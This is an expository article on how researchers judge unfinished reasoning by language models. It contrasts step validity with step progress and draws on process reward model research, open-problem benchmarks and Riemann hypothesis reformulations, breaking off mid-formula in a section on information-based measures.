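# Step Validity and Step Progress: Judging Partial Reasoning on Unsolved Problems

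## Background: steps, policies, reward models and three kinds of unsolved problem

Step validity and step progress are two ways of judging an unfinished piece of reasoning. Validity is whether each step is correct, and progress is how much closer the steps bring the reasoning to a solution. Suppose a teacher asks a class to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². One student checks the first twenty cases, writing 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3² and so on. Every line is correct, but she is about as far from a proof as when she began, because no finite list of examples covers every n. Another student uses induction, which works for this problem. He assumes that the first k odd numbers add up to k² and adds the next odd number, but writes it as 2k − 1 instead of 2k + 1. His last line is false, but correcting the sign gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)², which nearly completes the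 proof. The first student does better on validity, even though the second has made more progress.

Marking for errors judges step validity, which is roughly whether a step follows from what the solver may already take as given. Marking for closeness judges step progress, which is roughly how much nearer a step brings a solver to a full solution. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers grade the reasoning of language models, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) treat these as separate criteria (they call the second one utility) and point out that neither guarantees the other. People who train and test AI systems on mathematics have to make one judgement or the other at enormous scale, often with software, and increasingly on problems with no known solution.

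### Steps, policies and rollouts

A step is one unit of a language model's written solution, such as a line, a deduction or a command in a formal proof. Step boundaries are a matter of convention, so any score per step is partly arbitrary. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) cuts the text at each line break, while other researchers cut at sentences or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that models format their reasoning differently, so the same rule can yield steps of very different size.

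A partial solution is the problem together with all the steps written so far. Some papers call it a prefix or, in reinforcement learning terms, a state. A grader judges each step given the partial solution before it.

A policy is a model seen as a rule for what to write next. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a map from the problem and the steps so far to a next step. The map is probabilistic, so a policy run twice from the same partial solution will usually write two different continuations. Each attempt to finish the problem is a rollout. If 30 of 100 rollouts sampled from one partial solution end at the correct answer, the policy's chance of success from that point is probably near 30%. Researchers call this chance the value of the partial solution under that policy. The base policy is the model that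 a researcher is training or searching with.

### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

The simplest way to grade an attempt is to ignore the reasoning and compare the final answer with an answer key. Every answer in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is an integer, so a program can compare answers by matching characters. But wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. Uesato and colleagues had people read the reasoning behind correct answers. For one model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, readers found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions that ended correctly. That figure is an average over readers who often disagreed. It falls to 7.9% if both readers had to see an error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. Correct answers can rest on wrong reasoning more often when the problems are harder. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench,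 a benchmark of step errors, in which 51.8% of the correct answers to one set of olympiad-level problems rested on invalid reasoning.

Comparing final answers does not work for proofs, because the question already states the conclusion, as in "Show that the sum is n²." *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of two objections to training on final answers. The other is the lucky errors just described.

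Researchers therefore train models to do the grading. An outcome reward model reads a whole attempt and predicts whether it ends correctly, while a process reward model scores each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, training the process model on about 800,000 human labels of single steps. They then sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of recent exam questions and had each reward model pick one. The process model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the outcome model 63.8%. The two models were trained on different data, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favored the process model. The term "process reward model" covers any model that scores steps, whatever the scores measure. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list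 correctness, plausibility and progress as things the scores may predict, and using one name for all of them has caused a good deal of confusion.

Step scores have two main uses. One is search. In beam search, as Setlur and colleagues describe it, the system holds a fixed number of partial solutions, say two. It samples several next steps for each, say three, and scores the six resulting partial solutions. It keeps the best two and repeats. An early scoring error does lasting damage because the system never returns to a partial solution it has dropped.

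The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the system samples attempts, scores them, and shifts the policy's probabilities towards whatever scored well. With outcome rewards alone, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(y, y_x^{*}) \right]$$

where x is a problem from the training set D, y is an attempt by the policy π, y*ₓ is the reference answer to that problem, and R is 1 if the attempt's final answer matches it and 0 if not. J is then just the expected share of correct attempts. The reference answer sits inside the reward, so somebody must have it before training starts. Process rewards add a term for each step, but the usual automated way to produce them is to sample rollouts and count how many reach y*ₓ, which brings the answer key back in.

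For proofs, a proof assistant can replace the answer key. Proof assistants are programs, such as Lean, that accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Someone first has to write the statement in the program's formal language. A solver then writes the proof as a series of commands and can mark any gap with a placeholder. A file with a placeholder still compiles but does not count as a proof. The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and a mistake in that statement can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one.

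### Three meanings of "unsolved"

How much of this machinery still works on an unsolved problem depends on who has failed to solve it.

A problem may be *beyond the model*, meaning that the answer is known but the policy under training never reaches it. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model the list of connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. A program can check the path, but the model never found a correct one, so every reward was zero. They tried four training methods, and all four failed. Two of these score individual steps using rollouts, but no rollout from any partial solution succeeded, so the step scores were also zero. When they mixed in an equal number of easier stars, with five branches of five nodes, outcome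 rewards alone were enough. This is one small model on one artificial task, and they had to write their own versions of several methods because there was no official code, but rewards that are always zero would leave training without direction on any task.

"Never" here means never within the budget. A policy that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ of succeeding at least once in K attempts. At p = 0.001 and K = 64 that is about 6%, so the same problem can appear unsolvable in one training run and only hard in another. Partial credit sometimes gives the model something to learn from when no attempt succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) covers programming tasks on which no sampled program passed every test. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave the model its first useful signal, but this reward soon levelled off, and training had to switch back to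 the all-or-nothing reward.

When a problem is beyond the model, the grader can look up almost anything, so researchers must decide what to show the grader. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the full reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only the final answer, to avoid biasing them towards one route to the solution.

A problem may instead be *solved elsewhere*, meaning that people know how to solve it but the grader has no solution at hand. To train a grader for this situation, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that mostly ask for proofs, had mathematicians score sample proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, and trained a model to predict the score from the problem, the proof and a marking guide, without a reference solution. They argue that people can find faults in a proof without having seen another one. These problems are also known to have proofs that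 a strong student can find in a few hours.

Research mathematics has its own version. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own work that they had already answered, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone who graded an attempt during that week had only the question and their own expertise to rely on. The released proofs could not settle every attempt either, because a question can have several correct proofs and an expert has to read each new one on its merits. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialist referees to grade solutions by four AI systems, and one system solved a problem in stochastic analysis by a route unlike the human one. To assign the lower grades, referees had to do more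 than count errors. "Major revisions" meant a flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to repair, and rejection meant that the strategy itself was not clearly worth saving.

Finally, a problem may be *open*, meaning that nobody is known to have solved it. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 such problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, including Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. A grader of an open problem has the statement, its assumptions, any partial results in the literature, and the ability to redo a calculation. Li and colleagues rely on these resources. They chose problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to scrutinise, and had four AI models check the decisive steps of each submission.

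Some open problems come with a better check than that. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test, such as an object that must have certain properties or beat a known record. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) argues that the great majority of open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. His own benchmark, built at the research institute Epoch AI, uses 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, all stated in Lean, a proof assistant that can check the proofs. He thinks some of the formal statements probably don't match the original conjectures.

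A grader of an open problem may also not know whether a solution exists. Adamczewski reports an estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems in another Epoch AI collection have no solution of the required form. His benchmark avoids this difficulty by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, which leaves only the remote possibility that neither proof exists.

These labels depend on the date and on the grader. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research questions that were once open, dates each question by when evidence of a solution appeared, and notes that the status of problems on curated lists changes as people solve them. AI systems now cause some of these changes. In Adamczewski's tests, the best model to attempt the full set resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures at a cost of up to $50 each. Machine-checked proofs of those 147 now exist, so when the next small model trains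 on them, they will no longer be open problems, only problems beyond that model's ability. People can also be wrong about what the literature already contains. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted their second batch to contain problems that the contributors had solved but not published. During selection, a language model's search found a reference from which one candidate's result followed quickly, and the contributor asked them to drop it.

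A grader with a solution can check a doubtful step against it and count how many rollouts from each partial solution reach the known answer. If the problem has been solved elsewhere but the grader doesn't have the solution, the grader still knows that one exists. On an open problem, the grader may not know even that. The question is which of two judgements a grader can still make in that case: whether a step is correct, or whether it brings a solution closer.

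## Step validity: what it is for a step to be correct

A step is valid if it follows from the problem's assumptions, accepted results and the steps written so far. Validity therefore does not depend on the problem's solution or on anything the solver writes later.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) expresses this as a function, V(sᵢ | P, Hᵢ₋₁), where sᵢ is the step, P is the problem and Hᵢ₋₁ is everything written before the step. V is 0 if the step contains any of a list of reasoning errors, and 1 otherwise. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a prompt that works the same way. It has a language model review a solution to a physics problem one step at a time, without seeing the later steps or a reference answer. Another prompt in the same work supplies the answer, but only to help the reviewer find the first error, not to define what counts as an error.

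Whether a step follows also depends on which rules of inference the solver may use. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated small logic puzzles about invented categories, translated each sentence of a model's reasoning into formal logic, and checked whether it could be proved from the sentences before it. Given "Cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat", the step "Fae is a carnivore" can be proved with the one rule their reference proofs use, so they call it strictly valid. Given "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals", the step "Cats are mammals" needs another rule, so they call it only broadly valid.

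Some researchers use a weaker test, noted by Lee and Hockenmaier, which counts a step as valid if it does not contradict the earlier ones. Suppose a solver has shown only that n is even and then writes "n is greater than 10". This step passes the weaker test but not the stronger one. Steps that only avoid contradiction prove nothing, so a proof needs the stronger test.

### Truth, groundedness, coherence and completeness

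Whether a step is valid doesn't depend on whether its claim is true. The student who checked twenty sums of odd numbers might have written next, "so the pattern holds for every n". That claim is true, but the step is invalid because twenty cases don't establish it. If a puzzle states that all cats are reptiles and that Fae is a cat, "Fae is a reptile" is a valid step, though false. Saparov and He included puzzles with false premises so that a model could not succeed by recalling facts about animals.

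Grading instructions often conflate whether a step is true with whether it follows from earlier steps. *NeuReasoner* (2026) has a prompt for checking "local validity" that lists, among the errors to flag, a conclusion that does not follow from the previous step. The same prompt then limits the check to whether the statement is factually or mathematically false, so a true but unsupported sentence is an error under the first instruction but not the second. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if it is false or not validly inferred from the steps it depends on. The difference matters most on open problems, where an intermediate claim either follows from the earlier lines or doesn't, even if nobody knows whether it is true.

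Lee and Hockenmaier sort criteria for judging reasoning into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it is faithful to the information in the question. Their example is a step that says Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because 1879 + 76 = 1955. This separates misreading from bad inference, though a solver who misreads the question usually makes an invalid step too, since nothing supports the misread fact. Later inferences from that fact may all still be valid.

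A step is coherent if the earlier steps have prepared the reader for it. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nobody has explained where the 42 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that deleting a line from a correct solution can make the next line incoherent while leaving it valid, since it still follows from what remains. They also regard coherence as partly subjective. Two groups of annotators disagreed about whether the sentence "A part of something is present in that something" was a necessary step in an explanation.

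Completeness, which is not one of the four categories, belongs to a whole solution more than to any step. If a solver proves a claim for even n and stops, her steps are all valid but the proof is incomplete. She makes an invalid step only if she adds "so the claim holds for every n". *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless lists missing conditions and justifications as one kind of step error, so an annotator has to decide which step to blame for the omission.

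### Hard cases

The student who attempted induction wrongly wrote that the first k + 1 odd numbers add up to k² + 2k − 1. Suppose she continues, "so the sum is 2 less than (k + 1)²". The new line follows from the old one, so the deduction is valid even though its conclusion is false. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the new line an accumulation error and the original slip a native error. In their method, a language model first picks out each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. The model then checks the step against those premises alone, and a program traces the links between steps to find valid deductions that rest on faulty lines. The researchers report that checking steps this way raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage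 points.

The distinction lets a grader say exactly what is wrong with the new line, which is valid but not established. A line is established only if it and every line it depends on, back to the problem's assumptions, are valid.

A conjecture is a claim that people believe but have not proved, so it is not an accepted result. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A solver might use it to argue that every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes, by subtracting 2 from an even number or 3 from an odd one and splitting the result into two primes. If she writes "by Goldbach's conjecture, every number above 5 is the sum of three primes", the step is invalid, because she asserts something that nobody has proved. If she writes "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then every number above 5 is the sum of three primes", the step is valid. Her reasoning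 is the same, but in the second sentence she claims only what she has shown. If somebody proved the conjecture, the first sentence would become valid too.

A proof by contradiction begins with a line that the solver expects to be false, such as "Suppose that √2 is a fraction in lowest terms". This line does not need to follow from anything, because the solver is not asserting it. Each later line means "if the supposition holds, then this", until the contradiction allows her to drop the supposition and assert its negation. It would be invalid to present one of the lines in between as a fact that holds without the supposition.

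Automated checkers can mishandle assumptions made for contradiction. *VeryTrace* (2026) sorts steps into computations, assumptions and deductions. A program recalculates the computations, and a language model checks whether each deduction follows from its stated premises and whether each assumption is consistent with the problem. A proof by contradiction works because its assumption is inconsistent with the problem, so a perfect checker would reject that correct step. In practice a language model might well accept it, but only because it failed to detect the inconsistency.

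Most written proofs leave gaps that an expert could fill, and Saparov and He treat these gaps separately from validity. "Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal" skips a line, but its conclusion is provable from what comes before. The definition still needs a limit on the size of the gap, because otherwise "this follows from the axioms" would be a valid one-line proof of every provable theorem. The usual limit is what a competent reader could fill in without much trouble, so validity depends on the reader but not on the problem's solution. Lee and Hockenmaier find no consensus on how much a solver may leave out. In a proof assistant, the software's rules determine which gaps are allowed, rather than a reader's judgment.

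*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that tries to fill the gaps. When a step neither follows from the earlier statements nor contradicts them, a language model proposes missing premises, such as "a father is a parent". The system translates them into logic and keeps those that are consistent with what the solver has already established. This helps by making hidden assumptions explicit, but consistency is a weak test because a false premise can be consistent with everything written so far. On an unsolved problem, the missing premise may also be the hard part of the problem.

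Plans, guesses and analogies make no claim that could follow from anything. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to set aside such steps before checking starts. "If A > B and B > C, then A > C" contains a claim to check, but "Let us consider this approach" and "This seems reasonable" do not. A guess such as "perhaps the sum is always n²" is neither valid nor invalid, and it causes an error only if a later step treats it as proved. A grader that can only label steps correct or incorrect must still label these, and will probably judge them on something other than validity, such as whether the plan looks promising.

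### Labelling only up to the first error

Wrong solutions often contain steps that follow correctly from earlier false ones, and many researchers avoid judging these by labelling no steps after the first error. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to make a fair comparison with training on outcomes. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but step labels also show where it is, and labelling later steps would have given them a further advantage. The team also wanted to save labour, since an annotator with no final answer to check has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

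Zheng and colleagues give a reason that concerns meaning. If a solver miscalculates x as 2 when it should be 3, the following lines may obey the rules of algebra while using the wrong x, and their correctness becomes "ambiguous or debatable". The experts who annotated the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* therefore reported only the position of the first error, or that there was none. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, follow the same convention for the same reason, and build it into the formula that they use for training:

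$$\log p(j \mid \tau) = \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log r(c_j = 0 \mid \tau_{\le j}) + \sum_{t<j} \log r(c_t = 1 \mid \tau_{\le t})$$

Here τ is a solution with T steps, j is the position of the first error (T + 1 if there is none), and r is the model's probability that step t is correct (cₜ = 1) or incorrect (cₜ = 0), given the solution up to that step. The indicator in front of the first term is 1 if the solution contains an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution has five steps. If the model gives the first two a 0.9 chance each of being correct and the third a 0.2 chance, its probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Steps 4 and 5 do not enter the calculation.

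Calling a step "correct" can mean that it follows from earlier lines or that its claim is established. The two always agree before the first error but can differ afterwards, as with the student's "2 less than (k + 1)²". After an error, the first test can also become trivial, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The student's false line implies that the next odd number is 2k − 1, while the problem implies that it is 2k + 1, and together these give −1 = 1. If a grader lets her use everything on the page, no later step can be invalid. Checking each step only against the premises it uses, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, mostly avoids this.

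Researchers who do label the steps after an error use different rules. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a step that only restates an earlier error but marks a step incorrect if it uses the error to advance the argument. For example, if a model wrongly reports a dog bark and later picks its answer because of the bark, the later step is also incorrect.

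Newer models often notice and correct their own mistakes, which is a further problem for the convention. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) label a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach. To show the need for this, they tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the solver later corrected. The best model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second, and another fell from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues take this as a weakness in the reward models. But a model trained to mark the first error should mark it even if the solver later fixes it, so the drop is a failure only if the task is to judge the final solution.

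*InT* (2026) goes further and looks for the first error that the solver never recovers from, ignoring any that she later corrects or disputes. This helps find what ruined an attempt, but it no longer measures validity, because the verdict on a step depends on what comes later. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids this problem by treating reasoning as a graph of claims that the solver can add to, change or delete. The grader judges the current graph, which no longer includes withdrawn mistakes.

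### Valid steps that prove something else

*Right Is Not Enough* defines a solution as correct if and only if all its steps are correct, which amounts to multiplying the values of V together. Now suppose the problem is "Show that if n² is even, then n is even", and a solver writes:

1. Let n be an even number.
2. Then n = 2m for some whole number m.
3. So n² = 4m² = 2(2m²).
4. So n² is even.

Line 1 is a supposition, which a solver may make, and each later line follows from the one before it. A grader that checks only whether each step follows will find no error, and the product is 1. But the solver has proved that if n is even then n² is even, which is the converse of what the problem asked. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also requires the steps to be consistent with one another and with the final conclusion, and these four lines meet that requirement too.

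A grader can't reject line 1 just because the problem doesn't supply it, since the problem doesn't supply the first line of a proof by contradiction either. The fault appears only at the end, when the solver stops while still relying on the supposition and the last line isn't the required conclusion. The proof fails Saparov and He's standard for a whole proof, which requires a path of steps from the problem's premises to the conclusion it asks for but allows invalid steps elsewhere in the text. Here the premise is that n² is even, and no line starts from it. To apply this standard, a grader needs the question as well as the proof, but not a solution.

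## Step progress: nearer to a solution for whom?

A grader needs the question and the lines already written to judge whether a step is valid. Judging whether the step makes progress also requires some idea of what the solver still has to do, which people measure in at least four ways.

| A step makes progress if it... | Progress is relative to... | To measure it, a grader needs... |
|---|---|---|
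| raises a solver's chance of finishing | one solver, with its skills and budget | many attempts by that solver, and a way to tell which succeed |
| leaves fewer steps in the shortest proof | a set of rules and a library of accepted results | the length of the shortest proof before and after the step |
| reduces the problem to an easier one | whoever finds the new problem easier | a check that the reduction holds, and a judgement of difficulty |
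| gives information about the solution, including that a route is closed | what the solver already knew and could work out | the answer, or a list of possible routes |

Researchers often use one word for several kinds of step progress. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "utility" sometimes means that a step belongs to a known correct solution, and sometimes that the solver will probably reach the right answer after taking it.

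### A better chance of success

The advantage of a step a is the change that it brings about in the value of a partial solution s under a policy π. As formulas:

$$V_\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{a rollout of } \pi \text{ from } s \text{ ends in a correct solution})$$

$$A_\pi(s, a) = V_\pi(s + a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here s + a is the partial solution with the new step added. Setlur and colleagues define progress this way but write Q for the value just after a step.

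Suppose a student has a 30% chance of finding every x for which (x² + 3x)² − 2(x² + 3x) − 8 = 0. If she restates the problem in words, her chance is still 30%, so that step has an advantage of 0. If she writes u for x² + 3x, the equation becomes u² − 2u − 8 = 0, which she knows how to solve. Her chance rises to 55%, an advantage of 25 percentage points. If she instead multiplies everything out, she correctly gets x⁴ + 6x³ + 7x² − 6x − 8 = 0, but she has never solved an equation with x⁴ in it. Her chance falls to 10%, an advantage of −20 points.

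All three steps are valid, but their advantages are specific to this student. Another student who has learned to try small whole numbers would soon find that 1, −1, −2 and −4 solve the expanded equation, so expanding might not make the problem any harder for him.

The value before a step is the average of the values after each possible next step, weighted by how often the solver takes that step. If the first student restates the problem 55% of the time, substitutes 20% of the time and expands 25% of the time, her starting chance is 0.55 × 30 + 0.20 × 55 + 0.25 × 10 = 30%. A step's advantage is therefore relative to what the solver would usually have done next. A step that she always takes has an advantage of zero, even if nobody could solve the problem without it.

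A partial solution can also have a high value because of its earlier steps, even if the latest step made success less likely. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a beam search that ranks partial solutions by value alone keeps one whose last step lowered the chance of success by 5 points and drops one whose last step raised it by 20.

### Why progress needs a limited solver

Now give the equation to a perfect solver, meaning one that finds a proof whenever a proof exists. (To solve the equation is to prove that its solutions are exactly those four numbers.) No valid step can bring this solver any nearer, and the argument has four premises:

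1. A step brings a solver nearer only if it raises the solver's chance of finishing.
2. A perfect solver finishes whenever a proof exists.
3. It may build on the lines already written, or ignore them.
4. A valid step does not change whether a proof exists, because it only states something that already followed.

The perfect solver's chance of success is 100% both before and after the step if a proof exists, and 0% both times if none does. The advantage is therefore zero, and the good substitution scores no higher than restating the problem. A step can bring a solver nearer to a solution only if that solver might fail.

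Given unlimited time, a program could find a proof of any provable statement without reading the partial solution. It could generate every possible text in order of length and pass each one to a proof assistant until the assistant accepted one. Real solvers have limited time, so whether they find a proof can depend on the partial solution they start from.

As a solver improves, the differences between steps can widen at first, but they eventually shrink towards zero. Suppose the first student can make several independent attempts and recognise a correct one. With four tries, her chance of success is 76% from the original equation, 96% after the substitution and 34% after the expansion. The gap between substituting and expanding is then 62 percentage points, up from 45 with a single try. With 32 tries, her chance is above 99.9% from the original equation or after the substitution, and about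 97% after the expansion. Every step also has an advantage of zero for a solver that has no chance of success from any point. When Setlur and colleagues use a separate prover policy to measure progress, they therefore need one of middling ability for the problem.

Premise 3 matters because some tasks do not let a solver undo a step. In the Game of 24, an example that Lee and Hockenmaier use, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, she can add 5 and 7, subtract 6 and multiply by 4. But if she begins with 5 × 7 = 35, a correct calculation, even a perfect player could not make 24 from the remaining 35, 6 and 4. A valid line in a proof never rules out a solution, because it doesn't use anything up the way a move in this game uses up numbers.

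The same premise lets a perfect solver ignore invalid steps. Suppose instead that it had to hand in everything on the page, and that a grader rejected any proof containing an error. Valid steps would still leave the solver's chance of success at 100%, but the first invalid step would cut it to 0%. Measuring progress with this solver would amount to checking for the first error.

### Can proof length replace the solver?

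Someone could reject premise 1 and measure distance by proof length instead. Let L(s) be the fewest steps needed to finish from s. A step a then makes progress L(s) − L(s + a). In a formal system with fixed rules, L(s) is a definite number whenever a proof exists, even if nobody can find it. A perfect solver's chance of finishing is the same before and after the good substitution, but the shortest remaining proof may be one step shorter after it.

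So progress can be measured without a solver, but this measure is crude. If every line counts as one step, a valid step can't lengthen the shortest remaining proof, because the step can be left unused. It also can't shorten that proof by more than one step, because adding it to the shortened proof would then give a shorter proof than the original shortest one. Every valid step therefore scores 1 or 0, and an inspired substitution scores the same as a routine sum near the end if both are part of a shortest proof.

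Short proofs can also be very hard to find. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime, and the single multiplication 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 proves it. Someone working by hand could check this in minutes but might spend years looking for the factors. If a friend suggests dividing by 193,707,721, the shortest proof stays the same length, but the solver's chance of finding it rises from almost zero to near certainty.

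Length also depends on the rules and the library. If the library contains the theorem, the shortest proof is a single line citing it.

The greatest difficulty is finding L(s). Suppose a formal prover can choose among 20 commands at each point and has found a proof with 15 commands. Showing that no shorter proof exists requires ruling out every sequence of 14 or fewer commands, about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in total. Clever arguments might rule out many at once, but each extra command multiplies the number of sequences by about 20.

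Researchers who want to use proof length therefore settle for the shortest proof that some solver has found. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps remain in a Lean proof. To get training labels, they ran one automated prover on a large set of theorems, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and counted the steps from each point to the end. So the labels depend on the prover, even though proof length is defined without reference to one. If the prover found proofs of nine and six steps, a point two steps into the six-step proof would get the label 4, even if a three-step proof existed. Theorems it failed to prove supplied no labels.

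On an open problem, nobody has even an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. This was true of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, working with the language model Claude, then released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Mathematicians are also working through a rival 900-page draft written without AI. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that a much more concise proof may yet turn up, so the shortest length is still unknown.

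### Reductions and restatements

A solver reduces one problem to another by showing that a solution to the second would give a solution to the first. For example, suppose two students are trying to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². One reduces this to proving that the sum minus n² is always 0. The other reduces it to proving that the gap between one square and the next, (k + 1)² − k², is always the (k + 1)th odd number. Both reductions are correct, but the first student has only rearranged the problem, while the second needs one more line of algebra.

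The Riemann hypothesis has a great many reductions of this kind. It states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one line in the complex plane. In *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Connes, a mathematician who has worked on the problem for decades, cites a catalogue of over 100 equivalent statements and calls them "alluring but treacherous". One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias in 2002, is that for every whole number n above 1,

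$$\sigma(n) < H_n + e^{H_n} \log H_n$$

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Anyone with a calculator can check a case, but proving all of them is exactly as hard, logically speaking, as proving the original. Connes adds that statements of this form can be true without being provable, which would leave even a perfect solver with no chance. The Lean proof has since ruled that out for the Riemann hypothesis.

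Equivalence alone can't make a reduction count as progress, because in standard logic any two provable statements are equivalent. A useful reduction supplies a link that somebody can establish before proving either statement, and a second statement that the solver has a better chance of proving. Whether the link holds is a question of validity. In *A Simple Counterexample to Havil's "Reformulation" of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sondow (2007) showed that a published reformulation was not equivalent to the hypothesis and repaired it by weakening its conclusion, without needing a proof of the hypothesis.

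The second part is much harder to judge. One equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis seems to measure the distance to a solution directly. The hypothesis is true exactly when a number Λ, the de Bruijn–Newman constant, is at most 0. De Bruijn proved in 1950 that Λ is at most 1/2, and Rodgers and Tao proved in *The De Bruijn-Newman constant is non-negative* (2018) that it is at least 0. Mathematicians then lowered the upper bound to 0.22, to 0.2 and, in *Certified Collision Exclusion and an Unconditional Upper Bound* (2026), to 0.156821.

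These are real theorems, but the method behind much of this work could not have proved a bound of 0. *Effective approximation of heat flow evolution of the Riemann ξ function* (2019) explains that checking the hypothesis by computer up to a height T gives a bound proportional to 1/log T, so halving the bound means roughly squaring T. The bound of 0.22 relied on a check up to about 3 × 10¹⁰. A bound of 0.1 would need a check up to about 4.5 × 10²¹, and no finite check would give 0. The paper with the bound of 0.156821 dates from November 2026, the same month as Alpöge's proof that the constant is exactly 0.

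Another statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis shows how a grader might reject a reduction without having a solution. In 1927 George Pólya proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if every polynomial in a certain family, the Jensen polynomials, has only real roots. Griffin, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Jensen polynomials for the Riemann zeta function and other sequences*, proved that for each degree, all but finitely many of them do. This is further from a proof of the hypothesis than it sounds. Farmer (2020), in *Jensen polynomials are not a plausible route to proving the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that the result concerns what happens after differentiating a function many times, which destroys information about where its zeros were. Functions that violate their own version of the hypothesis behave the same way.

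Farmer also tested the Jensen polynomials that involve no differentiation. He took the cosine function, whose zeros are all real, and moved a few of them off the real line. The Jensen polynomials still had only real roots up to degree 118, so the change could not be seen in them, whereas it could be seen in the more ordinary Taylor polynomial at degree 20. His objection suggests testing any partial result by asking whether it would hold just as well if the conjecture were false. If it would, the result is weak evidence of progress, though even a result that passes this test may lead nowhere.

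Some partial results follow from a conjecture but do not imply it, so they run in the opposite direction from a reduction. In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript claiming such a result for the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn-Newman constant* (Hakimoglu-Brown, 2026) shows that the claim, if right, would lower the bound on Λ to 0.13963, which would improve one of the measures. It was less clear whether the claim brought anyone nearer to a proof. The newsletter post *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, as saying that it was "too early to say".

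### Information and closed routes

A step can also help by telling the solver something about the solution. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a measure that, in bits, comes to

$$I(t) = \log_2 g(a \mid q, t) - \log_2 g'(a \mid q)$$

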